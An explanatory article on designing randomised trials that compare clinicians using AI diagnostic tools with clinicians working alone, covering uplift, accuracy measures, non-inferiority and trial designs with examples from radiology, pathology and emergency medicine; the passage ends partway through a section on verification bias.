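# Randomised trials of AI-assisted diagnosis against clinicians working alone: design, endpoints and non-inferiority

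## What an uplift trial of AI-assisted diagnosis measures

In a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, chance decides whether clinicians can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they diagnose. The system may be software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, or a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. Clinicians in the AI-assisted arm normally keep the final decision. Clinicians in the clinician-only arm use their ordinary resources, such as reference works and search engines. The researchers compare how well the two groups diagnose.

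Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have an AI system and comparable people who do not. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describe human uplift studies as measuring how far access to an LLM shifts people's performance compared with how they would have performed without access. They call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also notes that "uplift" suggests a gain, while a treatment can have no effect or do harm. Uplift in diagnosis can be negative, and a trial has to be able to detect that.

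### Three comparisons

Reports on medical AI often conflate three questions. The most common in headlines is whether an AI system on its own diagnoses better than clinicians. Researchers answer it by giving both the same cases and scoring their answers, without needing any clinician to use the system.

An uplift trial measures whether clinicians who have the AI diagnose better than clinicians who do not. The system's answers affect the result only through what clinicians do with them.

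AI can also replace one of several clinicians reading the same case. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. If software does one of the two readings, 1,000 women need about 1,000 human readings instead of 2,000, plus any needed to settle disagreements. A trial of this arrangement tests the whole reading procedure, which can find as many cancers as before without any single radiologist reading better.

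Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, many of them outside medicine, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the distinction between the two comparisons still holds. Where a clinician must sign the diagnosis, using the AI alone is not an option, so the practical question is how much it helps the clinician.

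### A model and two physicians on the same 76 patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's LLM o1 with physicians on real emergency patients, among other tests. *Science* published the work in April 2026. The researchers randomly selected patients who had arrived at a Boston hospital over two weeks and were later admitted. For each patient they took the written record at three points: triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission. They gave these records to the model and to two internal medicine physicians, and asked each for a list of likely diagnoses.

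Two other physicians had already read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without being told who or what had written them. To hide the source, software had put every list into the same format and cut it to five entries. For more than 80% of lists, the graders could not tell whether the source was human. A list counted as a success if it contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

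epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) gives the published result for triage: the model succeeded in 67.1% of the 76 cases, the physicians in 55.3% and 50.0%. The gap narrowed as information accumulated. At admission, among the 79 patients in the preprint, the model reached 79.7% and the physicians 75.9% and 68.4%.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that this is good evidence an LLM can suggest diagnoses from real hospital notes, not just tidy teaching cases, but that it does not mean deploying the model improves patient care. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objected in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that neither comparison physician was an emergency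 specialist and that the model worked from notes the emergency team had gathered. She added that emergency doctors deliberately list rare but deadly conditions ahead of harmless ones that are more likely, which lowers their score when the test is the final diagnosis.

Better-chosen physicians would have answered Panthagani's first point, but the experiment still would not have tested AI assistance, because no physician saw the model's list. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the study "reflects only model performance".

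The separate totals for the model and the physician put only wide bounds on the effect of assistance. At triage, the model succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients and the stronger physician with 42. Suppose that physician had seen the model's list for each patient and chosen between it and their own. Always choosing the better list would have given 76 successes if the two had failed on entirely different patients, but only 51 if their failures had overlapped as much as possible. Always choosing the worse list could have given as few as 17. On these totals alone, uplift could lie anywhere from 25 fewer successes to 34 more.

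### Why the model's own score does not give the uplift

Clinicians sometimes already know the answer, sometimes ignore good advice and sometimes accept bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports on diagnostic decisions in Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer). In about 61% of decisions, the examiner was right beforehand, the AI agreed and the examiner stayed right, so the advice could not improve the diagnosis. In 8%, correct advice turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one. In 16%, twice as many, the examiner disregarded correct advice and ended up wrong.

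Wrong advice can reduce diagnostic accuracy more than correct advice improves it. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. This tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion is called automation bias. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures show how readers respond to wrong suggestions, not how often a real product causes errors.

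Some losses fit neither pattern. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first unaided and then with AI support. With the AI, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a net gain of 26 percentage points. In 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with the clinician's original, correct answer, so nobody would have predicted those losses from the AI's accuracy.

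Even a clinician who weighs every piece of advice in the same way can gain or lose from the same system, depending on what the system knows that the clinician does not. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, put this into a formula for yes-or-no questions with even odds. Let *h* be the strength of the clinician's evidence and *a* that of the AI's. Someone relying on evidence of strength *h* alone is right with probability Φ(√(*h*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. A clinician who adds the AI's evidence to her own as if all of it were new is right with probability Φ(*r*), where

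*r* = (*h* + *a*) / √(2(*h* + *a* + 2λ*a*)).

Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time alone (*h* = 1.42) and an AI is right 72% of the time (*a* = 0.71). Working with the same AI would raise her accuracy to 85% if none of its evidence overlapped with hers, but lower it to 79% if all of it did, because she would count the same facts twice. The formula simplifies how people reason, and Kong and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, not patients. But this overlap does occur in diagnosis, since a chatbot reading the clinician's own notes mostly gets information she already had.

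Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks in which the AI alone scored 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% unaided and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. In identifying birds, they scored 81% unaided and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are better at judging when to trust the AI.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, physicians without it 74% and GPT-4 alone 92%. On cases about treatment and next steps, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians with it 41% and physicians without it 34%. Physicians using GPT-4 gained little of its 18-point lead over unaided physicians on diagnosis, but most of its 8-point lead on management. Wei Xing, commenting in Science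 Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, suspected that the physicians in the management cases were deferring to the AI. That is possible, but the similar medians for GPT-4 alone and physicians using it don't establish it.

The way a trial presents the AI matters too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the Vaccaro analysis and found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10. Those studies tended to show better combined human–AI results, but the evidence is tentative and no study had varied the feedback itself. Planners also cannot easily predict who will benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which covers 140 radiologists, years of experience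 did not reliably predict who gained.

### What randomisation removes

If a hospital lets clinicians decide whether to use an AI tool, those who use it may diagnose more accurately because they were more careful to begin with or work shifts with easier cases. Comparing the hospital with itself a year earlier avoids that problem, but a new scanner or training course introduced in the meantime may also have affected accuracy. The before-and-after design of the ear study doesn't fully isolate the AI's effect either, because a second look at an image can change a diagnosis without any AI.

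Random assignment is unrelated to a clinician's skill, keenness or shift pattern, so these differences tend to balance out between the arms, as do those nobody thought to record. Both arms also work through the same months and the same changes in equipment, such as a new scanner. The difference in outcomes between the arms is then the effect of having the AI plus any remaining chance imbalance, which shrinks as the trial grows. Randomisation does not stop clinicians in the clinician-only arm from consulting a chatbot on their phones, or a supplier from updating the AI system halfway through the trial.

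According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, readers of any claimed result should be able to name the people and the task, the kind of AI access those people received, the estimated change with its uncertainty, the comparison group and the period. The emergency-room experiment fails on the second item because the researchers gave no physician access to the AI.

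### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and the confidence interval

A trial needs a reference standard to show that one arm diagnosed better. This is the best available way to establish whether a patient has the disease, such as a biopsy. The table shows 1,000 invented patients whom clinicians assessed without AI.

| | Clinician suspects the disease | Clinician clears the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
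| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have the disease | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the assessment identifies, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The overall share of correct answers is a poor substitute for these two measures because it is 89% here, while a clinician who cleared everybody would score 90% and find no disease. The success rate in the emergency-room experiment resembles sensitivity, but the experiment had no equivalent of specificity because a list of five diagnoses lost no marks for wrong entries.

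Clinicians can always raise sensitivity by suspecting more people, but this lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a way to assess performance separately from that choice. It is the chance that a person with the disease ranks above a person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a randomly chosen pair from the table, one with the disease and one without, the chance that the clinician suspected the first and cleared the second is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance of a tie, with both suspected or both cleared, is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Trials usually ask clinicians to rate their suspicion on a scale, which breaks many of the ties.

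A different 1,000 patients would give somewhat different figures. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. For a proportion *p* among *n* people, a simple version is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives 72% to 88% for the sensitivity and 88% to 92% for the specificity. The sensitivity is much less certain because it is calculated from only the 100 people with the disease.

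For the 76 emergency patients at triage, the formula gives intervals of about 57% to 78% for the model and 44% to 66% for the stronger physician. Both intervals are wide, and they leave out the uncertainty from testing only two physicians. Comparing them is also crude, because the model and the physician assessed the same patients.

A second, randomly assigned group of clinicians uses the AI with another 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased. They identify 86 of the 100 and correctly clear 780 of the other 900. Sensitivity is 6 percentage points higher than in the first group, with an interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 16. Specificity is 3.3 points lower, with an interval from a loss of 6.3 to a loss of 0.4. The AUROC rises only from 0.85 to 0.86. A press release could truthfully report that clinicians with AI found more disease, although they had mainly become more willing to suspect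 it.

### Better accuracy, or the same accuracy for less work

To show that one arm does better than the other, a superiority trial needs the whole confidence interval for the uplift to lie above zero. The interval for the hypothetical gain in sensitivity includes zero.

A non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new arm is not worse than the old by more than a stated amount, the non-inferiority margin, which the researchers fix in advance. The confidence interval for the difference between the arms must exclude losses as large as the margin. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw an LLM's standard answers to radiology cases scored 5.0 points higher than physicians without them, with an interval from −1.8 to 11.8. This does not show superiority, because the interval includes zero. It would have shown non-inferiority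 if the researchers had set a margin of 2 points beforehand, but not a margin of 1 point, because the interval includes a loss of 1.8 points.

A hospital has little reason to buy an AI system if diagnosis is only no less accurate with it, so a non-inferiority trial also needs to show a saving, usually in assessment burden: the clinician time, number of readings and follow-up work needed to reach a diagnosis. When AI replaces one of two readers, much of the saving comes from removing that reader, and accuracy is the main uncertainty. When AI assists a single clinician, the saving is also uncertain because reading and checking the advice takes time, so the trial has to measure both.

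## Choosing the arms and the unit of randomisation

Uplift is a difference between two arms, so a weak clinician-only arm raises it just as a better AI system would. Planners therefore have to decide what clinicians in that arm may use and whether the trial needs more arms. They then have to decide whether to randomise clinicians, patients, or the order in which clinicians work with and without the AI.

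### What clinicians have when they work alone

Clinicians working without AI can normally order further tests and ask colleagues for their opinions, and a trial that takes away any of these resources makes the AI look more useful. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without software that suggested a diagnosis. In both conditions they saw only digital images of tissue with the standard stain. Pathologists normally order further stains when the standard one leaves doubt, and the software might have helped them less if they had been able to do so.

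In breast screening, planners also have to decide how many clinicians make up the arm. One radiologist typically reads each mammogram in the United States and two do in Sweden, according to a comment on the cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter by a co-author of a 2007 study of mammography software. Double reading also differs between hospitals in Stockholm. At Karolinska University Hospital, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, the site of the ScreenTrustCAD trial (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*), neither radiologist can see the other's decision, so software that replaces the second reader does a different job there than it would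 at Karolinska.

The choice between one reader and two also determines what the result means. The review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 study by Gilbert and colleagues, in which 28,204 women had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person with older detection software. The two procedures found 7.06 and 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference of a single cancer. One reader with the software recalled slightly more women for further tests, 3.9% against 3.4%. These results are useful to a programme that wants to drop its second reader, but they cannot show that the software contributed anything, because the study did not test one reader without it.

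The hardest part of defining the control arm is now deciding whether clinicians may use their own AI tools. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites a figure of 66% of American physicians using LLMs. If a trial bars these tools, it compares the AI with a way of working that many clinicians have given up. If it allows them, it measures what the new system adds to present practice, but that baseline differs between hospitals and changes from year to year.

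A ban on AI also has to be specific, because search engines now build AI into their results and a control group with ordinary web access may get AI help without opening a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, notes that some researchers therefore limit their control group to the online resources of 2023. Whichever rule a trial adopts, its protocol should name the permitted tools, and the researchers should record which ones clinicians used.

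### Adding an open-choice arm or an AI-alone reference

A trial can include both baselines. Wu and colleagues compared no AI, a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and any tool the physician liked. Suppose that in a similar trial clinicians without AI get 60% of diagnoses right, clinicians with a free choice of tools 68%, and clinicians with the hospital's proposed system 70%. The system improves accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no AI. A hospital whose clinicians already use whatever they like would gain only 2 points, a fifth of what a two-arm trial against no AI would have shown.

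Measuring the AI alone takes little extra work, because the researchers only have to run the system on the same cases. It shows how much of the AI's accuracy the clinicians used. In the lung pathology trial, the software was right 97.7% of the time, and the pathologists were right 83.2% of the time without it and 91.7% with it, so they gained 8.5 of a possible 14.5 percentage points. If the software had been right only 92% of the time, the same result would have meant that the pathologists were gaining nearly as much as they could from it, and that a better interface or more training would achieve little.

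This comparison makes the AI look better than it is when people have already done part of its work, as when the emergency team wrote the notes that o1 used. It is fairest when the software reads exactly what the clinician reads, such as a mammogram.

### Whether the advice comes before or after the clinician's own view

Clinicians can see the AI's answer along with the case, or only after recording their own diagnosis. Showing the answer with the case can save time, but the clinician may then look mainly for evidence that confirms it. Showing it afterwards keeps the AI from influencing the clinician's first judgement, but it adds a step, and the clinician may be reluctant to change a recorded diagnosis.

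ScreenTrustCAD illustrates how much resistance late advice can meet. When a radiologist or the software flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of women whom one radiologist alone had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom only the software had flagged. Of the women they recalled, 3.4% in the radiologist's group had cancer, compared with 22% in the software's group. Although the panels recalled women flagged only by the software about a third as often, those flags led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often (1.0% against 0.5%, from multiplying the two rates).

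According to AuntMinnie, the researchers wrote that this behaviour may lead trials to underestimate the software's benefit. It does not prove distrust of machines, because the panels also knew that two colleagues had found nothing on the same mammogram. A radiologist who had seen the software's mark first might have judged the image differently. A trial should therefore show the mark at the stage the hospital intends to use, or randomise the timing as a further comparison.

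### Being given the AI and using it

Clinicians randomised to the AI-assisted arm can choose not to use the AI. Suppose a trial randomises 200 clinicians, 100 to each arm, and 60 of the 100 given a chatbot open it. The clinician-only arm gets 70% of diagnoses right. In the AI-assisted arm, the 60 users get 80% right and the 40 non-users get 65% right, so the whole arm averages 74%.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares the arms as randomised, whether or not the clinicians used the AI. It gives an uplift of 4 points, which is the effect of being given the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users gives 15 points. A per-protocol analysis, which keeps only participants who followed the assigned procedure, compares the 60 users with the clinician-only arm and gives 10 points. Both larger figures reflect the kind of clinician who chose to open the chatbot as well as the chatbot's effect.

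The trial can still estimate the chatbot's effect on its users if we assume that it makes no difference to clinicians who never open it and that nobody in the clinician-only arm uses it. The whole 4-point gain then came from the 60% of clinicians who used it, so their average gain was 4 / 0.6 = 6.7 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. The users would therefore have scored 73.3% without the chatbot, which is better than the clinician-only arm's average, and this difference accounts for the rest of the 10 points.

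A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the 4-point estimate, because some of its clinicians will ignore the system too. Someone designing a training course may be more interested in the 6.7-point estimate, though the trial cannot show that the 40 who never opened the chatbot would gain as much. The difference between the two estimates matters most for chatbots. Wu and colleagues found that some physicians who could use AI did not, and that users and non-users differed more than the assigned groups did. Non-use is much less of a problem with software that puts its result on every scan.

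### Written cases with randomised clinicians

The simplest design randomises clinicians to work with or without the AI, and both groups diagnose the same written cases. Goh and colleagues used this design in their trial of GPT-4. With written cases, researchers know the correct diagnoses, can include rare diseases, and can finish within weeks, before the supplier replaces the model. Because the answers don't affect any patient's care, researchers can also deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and see how they respond.

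The main objection to written cases is that much of the diagnostic work has already been done. Somebody has asked the patient the useful questions, examined the right part of the body and left out most of what did not matter. An AI that helps clinicians with such a summary may help less when they have not yet thought to ask the question that would settle the diagnosis. A trial's result may also depend partly on who wrote the cases and how they worded them. Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases in ways that should not have altered the right recommendation, and every LLM they tested did worse on the changed versions.

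Clinicians differ a good deal in skill, and each usually completes only a few cases. A trial that compares separate groups of clinicians therefore needs many of them, even if the AI makes a sizeable difference.

### Crossover reader studies

In a crossover reader study, the same clinicians assess cases both with and without the AI, in random order. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between clinicians cancel out. Those differences can be larger than the effect of the AI. Without the software, the accuracy of the eight lung pathologists ranged from 74.3% to 93.2%, a gap of 19 points, while the software raised average accuracy by 8.5 points.

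The price is carry-over, meaning that the first period affects performance in the second. It can happen in several ways:

- A reader may remember a case, or remember what the AI suggested for it.
- A reader may learn from the AI's suggestions and then do better without it.
- Practice with the viewing software makes everyone faster, whichever condition comes second.

Researchers usually shuffle the cases and put a washout period of some weeks between the two sessions, which helps readers forget individual images. This does little about learning, because a pathologist who has picked up a useful sign from the software will still know it a month later. Some studies avoid repeating cases. Wu and colleagues, for example, gave each physician six different cases, two in each condition. Memory of a case then cannot affect the results, but each physician sees different cases in each condition, so the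 researchers have to balance difficulty across conditions.

In a lung pathology trial, Guo and colleagues randomised four senior and four junior pathologists to start with or without AI software, with two of each in either group. All eight diagnosed 658 cases in both conditions, four weeks apart, which produced 10,528 diagnoses. They made about 5 correct diagnoses for each wrong one without the software and about 11 with it. The odds ratio for a correct diagnosis was 2.31, adjusted for the period, the task and the pathologist's experience.

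Averaging the published results of the individual pathologists by group and period gives these shares of correct diagnoses:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Software first, then without | 91.8% (with) | 84.2% (without) |
| Without first, then software | 82.3% (without) | 91.5% (with) |

The difference was 9.6 points in the first period (odds ratio 2.48) and 7.3 points in the second. Carry-over cannot have affected the first-period result, because nobody had yet seen any of the cases within the trial. The difference may have shrunk because pathologists who used the software first learned from it or remembered its suggestions, and so did better without it afterwards, or because one group had slightly stronger pathologists. A trial with two groups and two periods cannot distinguish these explanations, and a test for a change in the effect between periods was not significant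 (*p* = 0.18). Repeated viewing does not explain the benefit, which was at least as large before any case was seen again.

Other features of the trial are reasons for more caution. All eight readers worked at one hospital, which had also supplied some of the images used to develop the software. Six of them are authors of the paper, and one of those six helped design the study and analyse its results, although the paper describes the readers as unaware of the study's hypotheses.

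**Generalising over readers and cases.** One trial collected 10,528 diagnoses from only eight pathologists, whose individual gains ranged from 2.3 to 14.7 points. Treating each pathologist's gain as one observation gives an average of 8.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 12.4. More cases would hardly narrow this interval, because most of its width reflects how much the pathologists differed. The analysis by Guo and colleagues shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Their main interval for the odds ratio, 2.13 to 2.51, treats each pathologist's pair of readings of a case as independent of all other pairs. Grouping the readings by pathologist widened it to 2.03 to 2.63.

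The cases are a sample, as the clinicians are. When the software's suggestion was wrong, the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). Those readings came from 15 cases, each read once with the software by eight pathologists, and another 15 cases might contain errors that are easier to spot. A planner who wants results that hold for other clinicians and patients therefore needs enough clinicians and cases, and an analysis that treats both as samples.

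*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the same 30 readers with and without AI. The readers were 15 emergency clinicians, 10 general radiologists and 5 radiographers, who take the scans, from four National Health Service trusts in the United Kingdom. Each read 150 head scans without AI and then, after a two-week washout, read them again with qER, software that marked suspected abnormalities. Of the 150 scans, 98 showed a critical abnormality such as bleeding or a fracture.

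Sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.8% (interval for the gain, 3.4 to 10.6 points), while specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The primary outcome, AUROC, did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that the readers had mainly become more willing to call a scan abnormal. Among emergency clinicians, sensitivity rose from 81% to 88%, about the same as that of general radiologists working unaided. This gain could matter at night, when an emergency doctor may have to act before a radiologist reports, but it would also mean more false alarms.

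Everyone in this study read without AI first. A reasonable argument for this order is that it prevents readers from learning from the software before their unaided session. But, as in the ear study, it mixes the effect of the AI with that of a second look. Average reading time fell from 192 to 173 seconds per scan, but readers who had already been through all 150 scans in the same viewer might have become faster anyway. Randomising the order would have required no extra reading sessions and would have let the researchers estimate the effect of practice.

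Crossover studies also take place outside the clinic, usually with cases that include far more disease than clinicians normally see. The commenter on Topol's newsletter recalled that early reader studies of mammography software had suggested better accuracy, but large-scale data from routine practice later showed no improvement. A crossover reader study is a good way to find out whether an AI system can help and whom it helps most, but it is weak evidence of what will happen after a hospital buys the system.

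### Randomised patients

In a trial that randomises patients, clinicians have the AI when diagnosing one group but not the other. Often the same clinicians see both groups. This design suits software that processes a scan before anyone opens it, because the computer can show the result for one patient and hide it for the next.

The great advantage is that each patient then goes through one procedure from start to finish, so researchers can follow both groups for years and compare interval cancers (cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one), treatment, cost and survival. They can also see how clinicians behave when AI is part of the procedure, including whether they become careless or spend longer on difficult cases.

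Trials of AI-assisted diagnosis often need many patients because the disease is rare. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the early results of a Swedish trial by Lång and colleagues, who randomised 80,033 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Reading with AI support detected 244 cancers and double reading detected 203. The ratio was 1.2, but with so few cancers its confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 1.5.

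The other difficulty is spillover. Suppose clinicians get 70% of diagnoses right before the trial and 80% with the AI. If they learn from the AI and start getting 73% right in the clinician-only arm, the trial will show an improvement of 7 percentage points instead of 10. The risk is small for software that marks spots on a mammogram and larger for a chatbot that explains its reasoning, because doctors can apply what they learn from the explanations to later patients in the clinician-only arm.

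### Randomised clinicians with their patients as clusters

To prevent spillover, a trial can randomise clinicians, so that all of a clinician's patients are in the same arm. This design is called cluster randomisation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants can affect one another. If doctors at a clinic discuss cases or share a login, the unit should be the clinic. Cluster randomisation also resembles real adoption, because clinicians keep the AI for weeks, learn when it is reliable and fit it into their routine.

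Randomising clinicians instead of patients makes a trial more realistic but less precise. Patients of the same clinician share that clinician's habits and skill, so each extra patient a clinician sees adds less information than a patient of a new clinician, and the trial needs a larger sample. With few clinicians, chance can also produce very unequal arms. If Guo and colleagues had divided their eight pathologists into two groups of four purely at random, all four seniors would have ended up together about one time in 35. Their group would then have been 15 points more accurate than the other even without any software. The researchers prevented this by randomising seniors and juniors separately, and a cluster trial with few clinicians should do the same.

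Patients may also choose their doctor, and a receptionist may send complicated cases to the doctors who have the AI. It is safest to enrol patients by a fixed rule that does not depend on the clinician's arm.

A health service that plans to introduce the AI everywhere can randomise when each hospital starts using it. In a stepped-wedge trial, all hospitals begin without the AI and switch to it one after another in random order. ACCEPT-AI, a planned trial of qER (the software in the head CT study), has this design. The analysis has to allow for other changes over time, because the months with AI come later on average than those without.

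### Paired designs in which every patient is assessed both ways

In a paired design, each patient receives both assessments at about the same time, usually from different readers. Unlike in a crossover reader study, nobody has to read a case twice. In ScreenTrustCAD, for example, two radiologists and AI software independently read each woman's mammograms. The trial included 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. If any of the three readings was abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with the software's results in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

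Dembrower and colleagues studied a single group of women, without randomisation, and counted the cancers that each combination of readers would have caught. For example, a cancer counted for "one radiologist and AI" if the first radiologist or the software had flagged the mammogram.

| Who read the mammogram first | Flagged for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
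| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09. The interval is this narrow because the study applied both procedures to the same women. Both procedures found 242 of the cancers, the software alone flagged another 19, and the second radiologist alone flagged another 8. The uncertainty in the ratio comes from those 27 cancers. If two separate groups of 55,581 women had produced the same totals of 261 and 250 cancers, the interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.24, despite the trial having twice as many women.

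The drawback is that each woman had only one course of care. The 19 women whose cancers only the software had flagged were recalled and diagnosed, but with two radiologists and no software they would have gone home. Some of their cancers might then have caused symptoms within months, others might have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have done harm. Nobody can know which, because all 19 women were recalled. Dembrower and colleagues therefore say that their design cannot compare interval cancers between reading strategies. It also cannot compare treatment, survival, cost or the worry that a recall causes.

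The trial also could not fully reproduce the two procedures. The radiologists knew that two people were reading every mammogram, and a radiologist paired only with software might read more or less carefully. The panels saw the software's results even for mammograms that radiologists had flagged, so the standard procedure had some help from AI. When only the software had flagged a mammogram, the panel knew that two radiologists had seen nothing, whereas in the new procedure only one would have read it. Dembrower and colleagues think this led them to underestimate the software. Women whom neither the radiologists nor the software flagged had no further tests, so the trial could compare how many cancers each procedure found but could not measure the sensitivity of any procedure.

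AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that after the software replaced one radiologist in routine practice in 2023, flags and cancer detection rose and recalls fell, as expected from the trial. This before-and-after comparison is only a partial check on the trial's results.

In some paired studies, the AI has no effect on patient care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's software with the first radiologist on 115,973 past mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The software's sensitivity was 0.541, compared with 0.437 for the radiologist. Because nobody had acted on the software's results, the researchers could see which later cancers it would have flagged, including 25% of the interval cancers. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software raised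 detection by 17.7%. The result of such a simulation depends on how radiologists are assumed to respond to flags raised only by the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, they dismissed more than 95% of those flags.

### Matching the design to the question

| Design | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases, randomised clinicians | Do clinicians diagnose described patients better when they are given the AI? | Whether they would collect the right information themselves, and what would happen to real patients |
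| Crossover reader study | How much does the AI change the accuracy and speed of the same clinicians on the same kind of case? | Performance in a busy clinic where disease is rarer |
| Randomised patients | Does a procedure with AI change patients' diagnoses, treatment and later health? | The full uplift, if clinicians apply what they learn from the AI to patients in the other arm |
| Randomised clinicians, patients as clusters | What happens to patients when their clinicians are given the AI and get used to it? | Small effects, unless many clinicians take part |
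| Paired, every patient assessed both ways | Which procedure finds more disease in the same patients? | Later care, interval cancers and cost under each procedure |

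## Measuring diagnostic accuracy

Researchers can base the reference standard on tissue samples, follow-up or an expert panel. The choice can change the result, because a method that misses some disease may miss more of it in one arm than in the other.

### Establishing who has the disease

For cancers and polyps, the strongest evidence comes from a pathologist examining tissue under a microscope. This requires a biopsy or an operation, and according to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, tests this invasive or costly can be impractical or unethical for a whole screened population. So researchers usually follow people who tested negative to see whether they develop the disease. They miss slow-growing disease if they stop too soon and count disease that began after the test if they continue for too long.

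Many illnesses have no single decisive test, so researchers ask experts to read the whole record, including what happened later, and agree on a diagnosis, as two physicians did in the Boston emergency-room experiment. The experts should decide separately before they confer, and the researchers should report how often the experts disagreed. If they disagreed about a fifth of the cases, a 2-point difference between the arms may depend on who sat on the panel.

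Some studies use a reference test for some patients and follow-up for others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes PIOPED, a study of lung scans for blood clots that used angiography, an X-ray of the arteries, as its reference standard. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no evidence of a clot during follow-up.

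### When only some patients get the definitive test

Doctors normally send a patient for the definitive test because an earlier test was positive. For example, men have a prostate biopsy if a blood test result is above a threshold, so nobody knows how many men below it have cancer. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. Among the 1,000 invented patients from the earlier example, clinicians working without AI suspected disease in 80 of the 100 people who had it and 90 of the 900 who did not.

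| Who gets the definitive test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 90% |
| Only the 170 people whom clinicians suspected | 100% | 0% |
| Those 170 and a tenth of the 830 others | 98% | 47% |
| Those 170, with follow-up that reveals 8 of the 20 missed cases | 91% | 90% |

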